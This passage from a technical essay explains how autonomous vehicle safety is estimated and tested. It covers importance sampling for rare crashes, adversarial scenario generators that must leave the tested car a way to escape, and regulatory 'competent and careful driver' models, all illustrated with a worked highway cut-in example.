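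Omissions make a system look safer than it is. For example, motorcyclists riding between lanes might cause the tested car to crash as often as cut-ins do, making the true crash probability two in a million. If the generator concentrates on cut-ins and produces a motorcycle crash only once in 100,000 runs, that crash has a weight of 0.1, and a test of 1,000 runs has a 99% chance of containing none. The evaluator will then estimate a crash probability of about one in a million, half the true value, with a calculated margin of about 20%. By the formula above, a real margin of 20% would take 2.4 million runs. If the generator never produces motorcyclists, no number of runs will reveal the omission.

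This is also why importance sampling works poorly when only a few tests can be run. *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (2024) notes in general terms that the method is efficient under ideal conditions but may not converge to an accurate value when the number of tests is strictly limited.

Evaluators can guard against the milder kind of omission by setting a floor under the generator's probabilities. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) do this in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, using a method that adjusts the environment at every step of a run. They tested it on a simulated agent that had to cross a small grid without entering lava and that failed about four times in a thousand. Their estimate settled after 552 runs on average, compared with 19,306 for plain sampling. A floor keeps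 the generator trying every action in the simulator, but it can't add a road user that the simulator doesn't include.

### Bounds that err on the side of caution

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove that an evaluator may be unable to detect an underestimate from the results. In their theorem, X follows a standard normal distribution and is dangerous above γ or below −kγ. The generator samples from a normal distribution centred on γ. For k = 1 and γ = 4.75, each dangerous region has a probability of about one in a million. Roughly half of the generator's runs land in the upper region, but practically none land in the lower one, which is 9.5 standard deviations from the generator's centre. The runs therefore agree well with one another even though the estimate is half of what it should be. If k is below 1, the generator misses the more likely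 of the two dangers.

The same effect appeared in a two-dimensional example with two dangerous regions. A cross-entropy search that used a single bell curve found only one region and gave estimates about 50% too low, even though its calculated relative error stayed below 5% in nearly all settings. Adaptive multilevel splitting, which repeatedly copies the most dangerous runs and continues from them, gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. A cross-entropy search with two bell curves did well, but an evaluator testing a real driving program doesn't know in advance how many curves the search needs.

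The established remedy is to mix several distributions, each covering a separate dangerous region and centred on that region's most likely point, called a *dominating point*. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) traces this approach through earlier work on lane changes and car-following. To find these points when nobody can write down where the driving program fails, Arief, Huang and colleagues use a four-step method and settle for an upper bound on the crash probability.

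1. Run a first batch of scenarios from any generator and record which ones end in a crash.
2. Assume that danger only increases with each variable. If the car survived a scenario, it would then also survive every scenario that is milder in all respects. Count everything outside this proven-safe area as a possible crash.
3. Train a neural network to draw a smoother boundary, and shift its threshold until the region it labels safe lies wholly inside the proven-safe area.
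4. Find the dominating points of the remaining region, sample around all of them, and calculate the weighted estimate.

The region in the last step contains every real crash and some harmless scenarios, so the estimate is too high on average. That is the safer error for someone deciding whether to approve a car, since the car passes if even the upper bound is below the permitted rate. Arief and colleagues tried the method on a simulated car following a human-driven one whose acceleration changed at random every four seconds for a minute. They needed 1,000 runs, or about 400 seconds of computing, to check whether the crash rate was below one in 100 million. Plain sampling would have taken 3.7 months. The method is less efficient without the network. In one setting, the boundary was so jagged that it had 5,644 dominating points instead of 42, and in the two-dimensional example the upper bound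 was up to a hundred times higher.

The guarantee depends on the second step, which does not hold for every driving program. In the pedestrian-crossing experiment by Koren and colleagues, the car ignored people beside the road, so a collision was more likely when the pedestrian started farther away. An evaluator who assumed that a closer pedestrian is always more dangerous would have drawn the safe area in the wrong place. Arief and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee fails in such cases. Their search for dominating points also assumes that the random inputs follow normal distributions, and the bound applies only to the distribution of crashes in the traffic model.

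### A crash rate for lane changes

Zhao and colleagues were, as far as they knew, the first to use importance sampling and the cross-entropy method to create tests for automated vehicles. They took 403,581 lane changes from a field trial in Michigan and kept the roughly 174,000 in which the car behind was catching up. They described each one by the lane-changing car's speed, the gap between the cars, and the time to collision at the moment the lane-changing car crossed the lane marking. The tested car was simulated, with cruise control and an emergency brake modelled on the one in a 2011 Volvo V60.

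They estimated how often the car would come too close to the other vehicle (a conflict), crash, or crash and cause at least moderate injury. For the injury estimate, they weighted each crash by the probability of injury at its impact speed, so that severity counted as well as frequency. The margin of error was 20% at 80% confidence.

| | Miles of ordinary driving needed | Miles in accelerated tests | Ratio |
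|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts | 45,300 | 16.4 | 2,770 |
| Crashes | 47.1 million | 4,020 | 11,700 |
| Injuries | 47.0 million | 2,530 | 18,600 |

For conflicts, most of the saving comes from simulating only the lane changes. The first column includes 7.64 miles of driving for every lane change, and leaving that out accounts for a factor of about 170. Importance sampling accounts for the other factor of 16, since Zhao and colleagues needed 364 weighted runs where plain simulation needed 5,900. But they also simulated 1,000 lane changes beforehand, in ten rounds of search, and counting these, the saving in runs was at most about fourfold. Importance sampling helps more with crashes, because plain sampling wastes more runs when the event is rarer.

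The search adapted to the definition of danger. It mainly made the gaps smaller for conflicts, which Zhao and colleagues defined by distance, and mainly shortened the time to collision for crashes, because the emergency brake responds to that time.

All three versions of the cut-in fall within the limits of this traffic model. The model correctly gives version B, with the 5-metre gap, a lower probability than version A. But it gives versions A and C the same probability, because none of the three numbers records how long the lane change takes.

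The recordings also leave some doubt about how likely the most extreme cases are. An exponential and a Pareto distribution fitted the data on time to collision almost equally well, and Zhao and colleagues chose the exponential because it was simpler. Two such distributions can give similar probabilities for ordinary driving but very different ones for rare events. The exponential distribution in the earlier example puts one case in a million above 13.8, whereas a Pareto distribution with the same mean and a shape parameter of 0.1 puts about 90 in a million there. Importance sampling would estimate either number precisely, but only more data on dangerous driving could show which is right.

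Later work takes some of that information from crash records. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) describes a test in which simulated drivers make human errors. The researchers adjust the probability of each error until the simulated mix of crashes matches the real one. They assume that crashes increase in proportion to errors, which they call simplifying but necessary. This is reasonable for crashes that take one mistake. But if a crash happens only when two drivers err at once, doubling both error rates will quadruple the rate of such crashes.

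### Testing a whole driving program

A real driving program receives camera images and other sensor data, and shares the road with several vehicles that react to it. O'Kelly and colleagues extended the method to this setting by building a photorealistic simulation of a 2-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in California, with five other vehicles. To model traffic, they trained several neural networks to imitate drivers recorded on that road. This produced a distribution of driving styles, in which they could make some styles more frequent than others. The mix of styles and the vehicles' starting positions and speeds gave the generator about 500 variables to adjust.

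They counted a run as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold. The cross-entropy search learned to box in the tested car and to speed up the vehicles behind it by 20%. It produced between 2 and 20 times as many dangerous runs as plain sampling. For a driving program that used laser scans instead of camera images, they compared three estimates:

| Threshold | Plain, 1.3 million runs | Weighted, 100,000 runs | Plain, 100,000 runs |
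|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 s | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 19.8 ± 8.9 | 20 ± 14 |
| 0.15 s | 80.6 ± 7.9 | 66.1 ± 15 | 100 ± 32 |
| 0.19 s | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,080 ± 95 | 1,320 ± 115 |
| 0.20 s | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,640 ± 140 | 1,850 ± 136 |

The figures are dangerous runs per million, with standard errors. Weighting improved precision for the rarest events and made no difference at 0.20 seconds. At 0.19 seconds, the weighted estimate is about two and a half standard errors below the estimate from 1.3 million plain runs. The gap may be due to chance, but it could also mean that the generator under-represented some kinds of danger.

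The search took 500,000 runs (100 rounds of 5,000), five times as many as the weighted test that followed. If O'Kelly and colleagues had used all 600,000 runs for plain sampling, the result at 0.14 seconds would have been more precise than the weighted one. For a second program, which drove by camera, they used a much shorter search of 20,000 runs and found up to 18 times as many dangerous runs as plain sampling did. A developer can also reuse a search for several software releases if the same generator works for all of them.

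The gains are modest compared with those for lane changes because there are more variables. When a generator changes many variables independently, the weight of a run is the product of one ratio per variable. Suppose each ratio varies only a little, with an average square of 1.1 (it would be 1 if the generator left that variable alone). With three variables, the average squared weight is 1.1³, or 1.3. With 100 it is nearly 14,000, and with 500 it is about 5 × 10²⁰. A few runs then have enormous weights and the rest count for almost nothing. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) identifies the choice of generator as the main difficulty of importance sampling, especially with many variables.

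O'Kelly and colleagues dealt with this by keeping the generator close to the traffic model, letting the average of each driving-style variable move by no more than 0.01. This kept the weights under control and the simulated drivers reasonably human, but it also limited how many dangerous runs the search could produce. It also didn't correct a quirk in their danger score, which measured time to collision from the centre of the tested car. A vehicle alongside is closer to that point than one in front, so the most dangerous runs included many sideswipes.

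### Changing traffic only at critical moments

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to test a car over long drives without multiplying so many ratios. Most moments of a drive are harmless, and at those moments the surrounding cars can follow the traffic model, so the ratio is exactly 1 and doesn't change the weight.

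Every tenth of a second, the software estimates whether the tested car could soon crash. If it could, the software picks the most threatening neighbouring car and its most dangerous manoeuvre. A neural network sets the probability that the neighbouring car will carry out this manoeuvre. Otherwise, that car behaves as it would in ordinary traffic, as the other surrounding cars always do.

Feng and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning. A run without a crash received a reward of zero, and a run with a crash received a penalty that grew with its weight, because heavily weighted crashes make an estimate imprecise. To counter the curse of rarity in training, the researchers deleted the harmless moments from the data and joined up the critical ones, a procedure they call *dense* reinforcement learning. They first compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning on the simpler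 task of causing as many crashes as possible. The network learned the task with the dense method, which discarded 99.3% of the time steps, but made no progress with the ordinary one.

They then measured how many tests the method needed to estimate a crash rate to within 30% with 90% confidence. For the last two rows of the table, a real car running the open-source driving program Autoware drove on an empty test track and received data on simulated vehicles around it.

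| Test | Plain tests needed | Tests with trained traffic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car, motorway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

The track results are the most useful in practice, because a team can drive 156 tests but not 25 million. Feng and colleagues also checked the weighting in simulation, against 234 million plain runs on the two-lane motorway. The tested car crashed about 20,000 times as often in the trained traffic, but after weighting, the rate of each type of crash agreed with the plain runs. The same trained traffic also worked for a second driving model without further training, and testing was again about a thousand times faster.

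Even here, more crashes did not always mean a better test. The test on the two-lane motorway needed 91,000 runs, but about 9,300 would have been enough if all the crashes had carried equal weight. Feng and colleagues also tried training the network on runs it controlled. The crash rate rose steadily during training, but the resulting generator underestimated the true crash rate. They obtained correct estimates only when a fixed policy collected the training data.

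Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that on average they match the plain estimates from the same simulated traffic. Any artifact in that traffic affects both. For example, the surrounding cars in their simulations complete every lane change in one second. By the same calculation as for version C of the cut-in, that takes a sideways acceleration of at least 14 metres per second squared, more than tyres can provide. The frequency of lane changes may be realistic, but the tested car has less time to react than it would on a road. Feng and colleagues simplified the manoeuvre on purpose and say that their method also works with more realistic ones. They varied only the surrounding vehicles and the road layout, so the crash rates don't account for weather and other conditions.

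Developers have begun applying related techniques to commercial systems. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports tests of a self-driving lorry as another vehicle cut in on a motorway, with random errors in the lorry's estimate of that vehicle's position. Adaptive stress testing and a method based on diffusion models both found failures, but plain sampling found none. The researchers then looked for patterns of error shared by the failures, which gives engineers more information than a list of separate crashes.

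### Near misses as a source of data

Counting near misses also gets more information from each run. In simulation they are about a thousand times as common as crashes, according to University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars*, an account of a 2026 study led by Liu. If the tested car crashes in one cut-in per million and has a near miss in one per thousand, plain sampling takes about 96,000 runs to measure the near-miss rate to within 20%, compared with 96 million for the crash rate.

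Liu's team trained a driving program on near misses as well as crashes. Developers usually retrain a program on the crashes they have found, but Liu describes a "seesaw problem" in which each repair may bring back another form of the old fault or cause a new one. Adding near misses worked better, and the university reports a 90% improvement in safety performance at its test track. It does not give the crash rates behind that percentage, so the remaining risk is unclear.

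Estimating a crash rate from near misses is harder, because the evaluator must also know how many near misses occur per crash. That ratio can differ between driving programs. A program that always brakes late but hard may have many near misses and few crashes, while one that keeps a generous distance may have few near misses but still hit a motorcyclist it failed to detect.

Unlike a crash, a near miss shows that a collision was avoidable, because the tested car avoided it. If the other car leaves a gap of only 5 metres, as in version B of the cut-in, the collision adds to the estimated crash rate in proportion to how often such cut-ins occur, whether or not any car could have braked in time.

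## The case for requiring that a scenario can be survived

Other researchers, and the regulators who approve automated cars, want to judge the tested system only on scenarios that it could have survived. They consider a scenario fair if it obeys physics and a competent driver could avoid crashing. A crash in such a scenario gives developers something to improve, because a better driving program would have avoided it.

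A collision is *avoidable* if the tested system could have prevented it by some physically possible action. Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024) argue in *FREA* that unavoidable collisions spoil training as well as testing. A program that learns by trial and error is penalized for them whatever it does, so it can't learn from them which action was right.

### Physics and avoidability in the cut-in

The physics of the lane change comes first. The gentlest way to move sideways by 3.5 metres, about the width of a lane, and end up driving straight is to accelerate sideways for half the time and decelerate for the other half. In a time T this covers a distance of aT²/4, so the acceleration needed is

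a = 4 × 3.5 / T²

The 2-second lane change in versions A and B needs an acceleration of 3.5 metres per second squared, which tyres can provide. Version C needs 56 metres per second squared, which is far beyond their grip, so version C is impossible. Even on a dry road, no ordinary car can change lanes in less than about 1.2 seconds.

To find out whether the tested car could avoid the crash, suppose that the other car holds its speed of 20 metres per second. The tested car is closing at v = 10 metres per second. If its driver takes a time ρ to react and then brakes at a rate b, it needs a gap of

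d = vρ + v²/2b

Braking at 7 metres per second squared takes 7.1 metres, and a reaction time of 0.75 seconds adds 7.5, for a total of 14.6 metres. Version A leaves 20 metres, so the crash is avoidable. Version B leaves 5 metres, which is too little for the braking alone. Swerving would not help either, because the car would have to move sideways by its own width, about 1.8 metres, within half a second. That requires a sideways acceleration of 14 metres per second squared.

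These verdicts depend on what the other car does after moving in. If it braked to a stop at 8 metres per second squared, the tested car would need 39 metres even with no reaction time, and the crash in version A would be unavoidable too.

They also depend on when we start timing. In version B, the other car takes two seconds to change lanes, and the gap is still 25 metres when it begins. A driver who reacts to its first sideways movement needs only 14.6 metres and avoids the crash. If we start early enough, nearly every crash is avoidable, because the driver could have chosen not to make the trip. A usable rule therefore has to specify what a driver should notice, and how soon.

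### "Reasonably foreseeable and preventable"

Regulators have used a description of a driver to define which collisions are avoidable. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 kilometres per hour, on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. Such a system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". ISO 34502, an international standard for testing automated driving with scenarios, uses the same phrase.

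"Foreseeable" and "preventable" are separate conditions, because whether a cut-in is foreseeable depends on what happens in traffic, while whether the crash is preventable depends on what a driver can do about it. JAMA's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0*, from the Japanese carmakers' association, covers them in separate chapters. It uses real traffic data to set the foreseeable range and the performance of a "competent and careful" driver to determine what is preventable.

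The UN regulation offers two mathematical models of such a driver as guidance. Both can brake but not steer (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024, *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*).

The first model does not react to a neighbouring car until it strays more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. It then allows 0.4 seconds for perceiving the risk and another 0.75 seconds for reaching the brake. After that, it brakes as soon as the time to collision is below 2 seconds, reaching a deceleration of 7.6 metres per second squared in 0.6 seconds. The second model brakes in proportion to the threat, at up to 4 metres per second squared when a situation begins to look unsafe and up to 6 when a crash is imminent.

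The next table applies the first model to the cut-in, with the other car moving sideways as in the calculation above.

| Version | Model starts braking, after the lane change begins | Gap at that moment | Gap it needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 s | 20 m | 9.5 m | No crash |
| B | 1.6 s | 8.9 m | 9.5 m | Crash at 3 m/s |
| C | 1.3 s | 12.3 m | 9.5 m | No crash |

By this standard, the crash in version B is unpreventable, though a driver who braked 0.06 seconds earlier would have avoided it. The model survives version C, a lane change that no car can make, so checking whether a crash is avoidable cannot replace checking whether the scenario is physically possible.

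Olleja and colleagues tested whether these models are as competent as the drivers they represent. They used 38 near-crashes from SHRP2, a study that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 American volunteers. In each case another car had cut in and the volunteer had braked in time. The researchers removed the volunteer's braking from the recording, kept the car at a constant speed until the model triggered braking, and let the model control the car from then on.

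The first model crashed in three of the 38 cases. The second generally braked much earlier than the volunteers. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the first does not behave like a competent and careful driver and that the second seems overly careful.

The comparison is somewhat biased against the models, since near-crashes include only cases in which the human avoided a crash. The researchers also left out drivers who were distracted or who steered away. In a sample that included real crashes, the models might avoid some that people did not. Even so, the first model's three failures count against using it to judge which crashes are preventable. Ordinary drivers prevented those crashes, and an evaluator who relied on the model would excuse an automated car for crashing in the same situations.

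### The largest feasible region

*Reachability analysis* checks whether any driver could avoid a collision, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose a particular driver. It starts with the set of states in which the cars have already collided. It then adds every state from which all the tested car's possible actions lead to a state already in the set, and repeats this step until there are no more to add. The car can still avoid a collision from any of the remaining states, which researchers call its *largest feasible region*.

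The cut-in is simple enough to solve by hand if we describe it by the gap d and the closing speed v. If the other car holds its speed and the tested car can brake at 7 metres per second squared, the region contains every state in which

d ≥ v²/14

At a closing speed of 10 metres per second the boundary lies at 7.1 metres, and at 20 it lies at 28.6.

In general, let h(s) be negative in a state s where the cars are safely apart, and positive where they touch or nearly touch. A *policy* π is a rule that picks an action in every state. The value of a state is

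V*(s) = min over π of [max over t of h(s_t)], starting from s

The inner part finds the worst moment of a drive, and the outer part picks the policy whose worst moment is least bad. If V*(s) is zero or less, at least one policy avoids a collision for the whole drive, so s belongs to the region.

Calculating V* exactly soon becomes impractical as variables are added. A grid with 100 steps each for the gap and the closing speed has 10,000 cells. Two cars, each with two coordinates, a speed and a heading, require eight variables, which makes 10¹⁶ cells at 100 steps per variable. Recent generators therefore approximate V* with a neural network trained on examples of driving.

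### Attackers that must leave a way out

FREA, the generator built by Chen and colleagues, first learns the region and then trains an attacking car to respect it. To learn the region, they recorded 300,000 samples of simulated driving. Two driving programs each supplied 100,000 samples in ordinary traffic, and one of them supplied another 100,000 while another car attacked it.

One network estimates the worst moment that follows each action in the recordings, and a second estimates V*, the result of the best action. Chen and colleagues train the second network with an error that counts overestimates nine times as much as underestimates, which pulls V* towards the result of the best recorded action. Taking the minimum over all actions would be risky, because the estimates are unreliable for actions that the recordings don't contain.

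The attacker is rewarded for reaching a point on the tested car's route before that car does. But if a move takes the tested car outside the region, the training stops favouring the attack and favours moves that bring the car back inside.

Chen and colleagues ran FREA's attacker at junctions in two simulated towns. The tested car crashed in 5.0% of runs in one town and 5.7% in the other. Without the constraint, the same kind of attacker caused crashes in 37.5% and 30.0% of runs. The constrained attacker still produced more close calls than ordinary traffic. Chen and colleagues consider the low crash rate a success because they wanted close calls without unavoidable collisions.

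They also trained driving programs against each attacker to see which one helped them learn most. When tested in ordinary traffic in the first town, a program trained with FREA crashed in 3% of runs, compared with 17% after training against the unconstrained attacker and 11% after training in ordinary traffic. In the second town, all three crashed in about 40% of runs. The claim that driving programs learn poorly from unavoidable crashes therefore has some support, but only from one of the two towns.

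The learned region also has weaknesses. By definition it covers every possible policy, but the network was trained only on what two driving programs did. If neither escaped by driving onto the hard shoulder, the network is unlikely to count that as an escape. It also learned from how other cars moved in the recordings, and a newly trained attacker may move differently. Chen and colleagues report that the region shifts with the training settings, which they attribute mainly to the limited data.

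A survivable scenario can still be strange. In one failure that Chen and colleagues show, the attacker misses the tested car and then tries again in reverse. The tested car could escape, and the scene is physically possible, but few real drivers would drive this way.

### What survivability costs in danger and realism

*SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines the feasible region with a model of human driving. Twice a second, a traffic model ranks 3,969 combinations of acceleration and turning rate by how likely a human driver would be to choose them. The software keeps the 20 most likely moves. Among those that leave the tested car inside the region, it picks the one that brings the attacker closest to that car. If all 20 would take the tested car outside the region, it picks the one that the network rates as least bad.

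The researchers generated attacks in 1,000 recorded scenes from Waymo's open dataset and 1,000 from nuPlan, another collection of real driving. To measure danger, they moved the tested car by log replay and calculated the collision rate, the share of scenarios in which the attacker hit it. They then had a driving program called DiffusionPlanner control the car as a reference driver, and calculated the *solution rate*, the share of scenarios it got through without a collision. They also measured how much the distribution of the attackers' speeds differed from that of the recorded cars, with zero meaning that the two match.

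| Generator | Waymo: collision rate | Waymo: solution rate | Waymo: speed mismatch | nuPlan: collision rate | nuPlan: solution rate | nuPlan: speed mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-BMT | 0.915 | 0.324 | 0.251 | 0.877 | 0.310 | 0.287 |
| ReGentS | 0.733 | 0.510 | 0.259 | 0.617 | 0.534 | 0.291 |
| SAFE-SIM | 0.616 | 0.549 | 0.197 | 0.749 | 0.615 | 0.201 |
| FREA | 0.536 | 0.719 | 0.213 | 0.590 | 0.691 | 0.225 |
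| SaFeR | 0.761 | 0.865 | 0.161 | 0.757 | 0.801 | 0.179 |

Adv-BMT generates the most dangerous scenarios on both datasets, and DiffusionPlanner survives less than a third of them. SaFeR's scenarios are somewhat less dangerous but much more survivable.

A useful test is both dangerous and survivable, and the two rates limit the share of such tests each generator could have produced. If both rates describe the same scenarios, at least 63% of SaFeR's Waymo scenarios are both (0.761 + 0.865 − 1). The share cannot exceed the lower of a generator's two rates, so no other generator can have more than 55% on Waymo. On nuPlan, SaFeR's minimum is 56%, which FREA and SAFE-SIM could in principle have matched.

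Cui and colleagues' experiment can't establish their claim that most of Adv-BMT's collisions are theoretically unavoidable, because a better driver might have escaped where DiffusionPlanner crashed. DiffusionPlanner survived 32% of Adv-BMT's Waymo scenarios, so at least that share is survivable in the simulator, and the true share could be much higher. An evaluator could narrow the range by having several strong driving programs attempt each scenario, or by searching for an escape with full knowledge of the attacker's path.

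The choice of reference driver may also favour SaFeR. That driver, DiffusionPlanner, was one of the driving programs that supplied the data for SaFeR's feasible region. The network may therefore have learned to steer the attacker away from situations in which DiffusionPlanner fails, including some that another driver could survive.

Cui and colleagues then changed parts of the method and repeated the Waymo test.

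| Version of SaFeR | Collision rate | Solution rate | Speed mismatch | Acceleration mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 likeliest moves | 0.203 | 0.901 | 0.153 | 0.471 |
| 20 likeliest moves (standard) | 0.761 | 0.865 | 0.161 | 0.499 |
| 50 likeliest moves | 0.794 | 0.817 | 0.495 | 0.630 |
| 100 likeliest moves | 0.805 | 0.801 | 0.517 | 0.796 |
| 20 moves, no feasible region | 0.827 | 0.527 | 0.187 | 0.501 |
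| 20 moves, simpler traffic model | 0.793 | 0.720 | 0.205 | 0.519 |

Without the feasible region, the solution rate falls from 0.865 to 0.527, while the attackers' speeds and accelerations remain nearly as realistic. Moves that look ordinary can evidently combine into a scenario that cannot be survived.

Widening the choice from 20 moves to 50 has the opposite effect, tripling the speed mismatch while lowering the solution rate only slightly, to 0.817. DiffusionPlanner can still escape from most of these attackers, but they no longer drive at the speeds of real cars. A generator that enforces either survivability or realism doesn't automatically provide the other.

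### A limit that does not depend on the driver

In *ScenePilot*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) object to FREA's region because they consider it tied to one driving program. A better program may be able to recover from situations that this one cannot, and those are the situations that reveal a fault. They look for scenarios in a "boundary band", where physics allows an escape but the tested program crashes.

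The objection applies to FREA's network but not to its definition of the region. Chen and colleagues define the region over all policies, and the network's estimate of it depends on particular programs only because those programs supplied the data.

Ruan and colleagues replace the learned region with formulas. They start from the safe distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), remove the reaction time and let both cars brake as hard as they can. For two cars travelling in the same direction, with the rear car at speed v_r and the front car at v_f, the limit is the larger of

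v_r² / 2a_r − v_f² / 2a_f and (v_r − v_f)² / 2(a_r − a_f)

where a_r and a_f are their hardest braking rates. The first expression compares stopping distances. The second matters only if the rear car can brake harder than the front one, because the gap may then be smallest while both are still moving. There are similar limits for sideways movement and for oncoming cars. A feasibility score combines the shortfalls in both directions and allows for how far the cars could separate sideways before the impact.

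During training, the attacker normally learns to raise the tested program's risk of crashing. When the feasibility score is too low or about to be, the attacker learns to restore it instead. Ruan and colleagues also vary the margin they require between the score and its limit. With a margin of up to 0.1, 37.6% of training runs ended in a crash. With a margin between 0.3 and 0.35, 7.0% did, and at 0.35 none did.

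The limit is less physical than its name suggests. In their experiments, Ruan and colleagues capped braking at 3 metres per second squared for the tested car and 4 for the others, whereas the UN reference drivers brake at 6 to 7.6. The formula also assumes that the front car brakes to a stop, whatever it does in the scenario. With these settings, the tested car in the cut-in would need a gap of 100 metres. By that standard, braking can't prevent the crash in version A, but braking at 2.5 metres per second squared is enough if the other car holds its speed. The score is therefore biased towards rejecting scenarios that a real car could survive by braking.

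Ruan and colleagues compared ScenePilot with seven other generators on eight types of traffic situation. Three driving programs trained by reinforcement learning crashed in an average of 89.3% of ScenePilot's scenarios. They crashed in 83.1% of the scenarios from ChatScene, the next best generator, and in 82.0% of those from ScenGE, which starts from traffic rules.

These were weak driving programs that received only four numbers: the distance to the next point on the route, the car's speed, its rate of turning, and whether a vehicle was in front. On 100 left turns across traffic, three stronger driving systems crashed in only 11%, 15% and 16% of ScenePilot's scenarios. The same systems crashed in 9%, 0% and 4% of the scenarios from KING, an older generator, so ScenePilot was still the harder test.

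To show that ScenePilot's scenarios obey physics, Ruan and colleagues count the moments before each crash when the feasibility score is negative. They find fewer than for ChatScene, but they trained ScenePilot to keep that score high, and ChatScene had no such training. The result shows that the training worked, but it is not independent evidence that the scenarios are survivable, because any error in the score affects both the training and the evaluation.

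The fine-tuning experiment provides better evidence. Ruan and colleagues fine-tuned one of the driving programs on scenarios from eight routes for each type of situation, then tested it on two other routes. The test scenes came from several generators.

| Share of test scenes ending in a crash | Before | After training on ChatScene | After training on ScenePilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight situations | 85.4% | 13.4% | 7.2% |
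| Lane changing | 77.5% | 55.0% | 12.5% |
| Unprotected left turn | 85.0% | 40.0% | 7.5% |
| Obstacle on a straight road | 95.0% | 5.0% | 20.0% |
| Obstacle while turning | 85.0% | 2.5% | 17.5% |

ScenePilot's lead comes mainly from lane changes and left turns, while training on ChatScene's scenarios worked better for obstacles. For both generators, the researchers tried several saved versions of the program and reported the one with the fewest crashes, which probably makes the figures somewhat optimistic.

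Since the retrained program got through about 93% of the test scenes, at least that share must have been survivable in the simulator. But a program can also learn to avoid crashes by stopping before it reaches the dangerous encounter. Ruan and colleagues guarded against this by requiring the program to complete more than 30% of its route on average, because the attacks usually begin after that point.

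### A simple rule for labelling crashes

Evaluators who already have a list of crashes may want a quick way to sort it. Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026), in *Teach-to-Crash*, look at the last two seconds before each one. They call the crash avoidable if, at any moment they sample, the tested car had at least 5 metres of room at the side, or if the clear distance ahead was more than

v²/2a + 1.5 metres

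Here v is the car's own speed and a is 6.5 metres per second squared. The rule leaves out reaction time and requires that the car be able to stop completely. Ghazal and colleagues chose the values themselves and describe the rule as a heuristic that does not replace reachability analysis.

The cut-in shows why they are cautious. Suppose the tested car never brakes, there is no room at the side, and clear distance means free road in the car's own lane. At 30 metres per second, the rule requires 71 metres of clear distance. In version A, the crash comes two seconds after the lane change ends. The other car is within 20 metres for those two seconds, so the crash counts as unavoidable under the rule. In version B, the crash comes half a second after the lane change ends. Two seconds before the crash, the other car was still in its own lane and the road ahead was clear, so the crash counts as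 avoidable. The rule ranks the two versions the wrong way round because it treats the car in front as a stationary obstacle.

The checks differ so much in their assumptions that they require very different gaps for the same two cars:

| Check | Reaction time | Hardest braking | What the other car does | Gap needed in the cut-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation at the start of this section | 0.75 s | 7 m/s² | Holds its speed | 15 m |
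| First UN reference driver | 1.15 s | 7.6 m/s² | Holds its speed | 21 m |
| Teach-to-Crash | None | 6.5 m/s² | Stands still | 71 m |
| ScenePilot's braking limit | None | 3 m/s² | Brakes at 4 m/s² | 100 m |

Ghazal and colleagues used their rule to compare generators on a simulated highway. Their own generator uses one language model to write scenarios and a stronger one to redirect it when progress stalls. With the tested car driving at 60 miles per hour, 39.8% of the resulting crashes counted as avoidable under the rule. When they lowered the car's speed to 48 miles per hour, the figure rose to 80.3%, partly because the distance the rule requires fell from 57 metres to 37.

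The faster a car drives, the more of its crashes are already unavoidable when the danger appears. An evaluator who looks only at the last moments and discards unavoidable crashes would therefore ignore crashes caused by the car's own speed. Starting the evaluation earlier solves this problem, but it requires a judgment about how fast a careful driver would have been going.

### Crashes that no driver could avoid

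Researchers who weight scenarios by probability object that unavoidable crashes also hurt passengers, so an evaluator who removed all such crashes would underestimate the crash rate.

A car can also reduce the harm in a crash it can't prevent. If the tested car in version B began braking at 7 metres per second squared the instant the lane change ended, it would hit the other car at 5.5 metres per second instead of 10. Impact energy is proportional to the square of that speed, so it would fall by 70%. A test suite without unavoidable crashes would never show whether the car still brakes in such a situation.

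Defenders of the survivability requirement can accept both points and still exclude unavoidable crashes from the pass mark. The United Nations regulation is compatible with this. It defines an emergency manoeuvre as one that avoids or mitigates a collision, and according to Olleja and colleagues, an automated car should reduce risk at least as well as a competent and careful driver could. An evaluator can therefore compare the severity of a crash with what the reference driver would have achieved. In version B the first reference driver hits the other car at 3 metres per second, so a tested car that hits it at 10 has done much worse.

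That answers the objection about harm, as long as the evaluator scores unavoidable crashes separately instead of deleting them. The objection about risk remains, because an estimate of the crash rate still has to include version B. Only version C, which is impossible, stays out of both calculations.

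## The case for trusting models trained on real data

Rules about physics and escape routes cover little of how people drive. FREA's attacker, for example, could satisfy such rules while chasing the tested car in reverse. Other researchers rely on generative models to keep scenarios plausible. They think a model trained on enough real driving data or video will do this even in situations that nobody has recorded.

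They expect this because a model can recombine what it has learned. A fleet may never have recorded a cut-in during a hailstorm, but its recordings contain many cut-ins and some hail. A model that has learned how cars change lanes and how drivers behave in bad weather could combine the two without a specific rule. It would also rarely produce version C of the cut-in, the half-second lane change.

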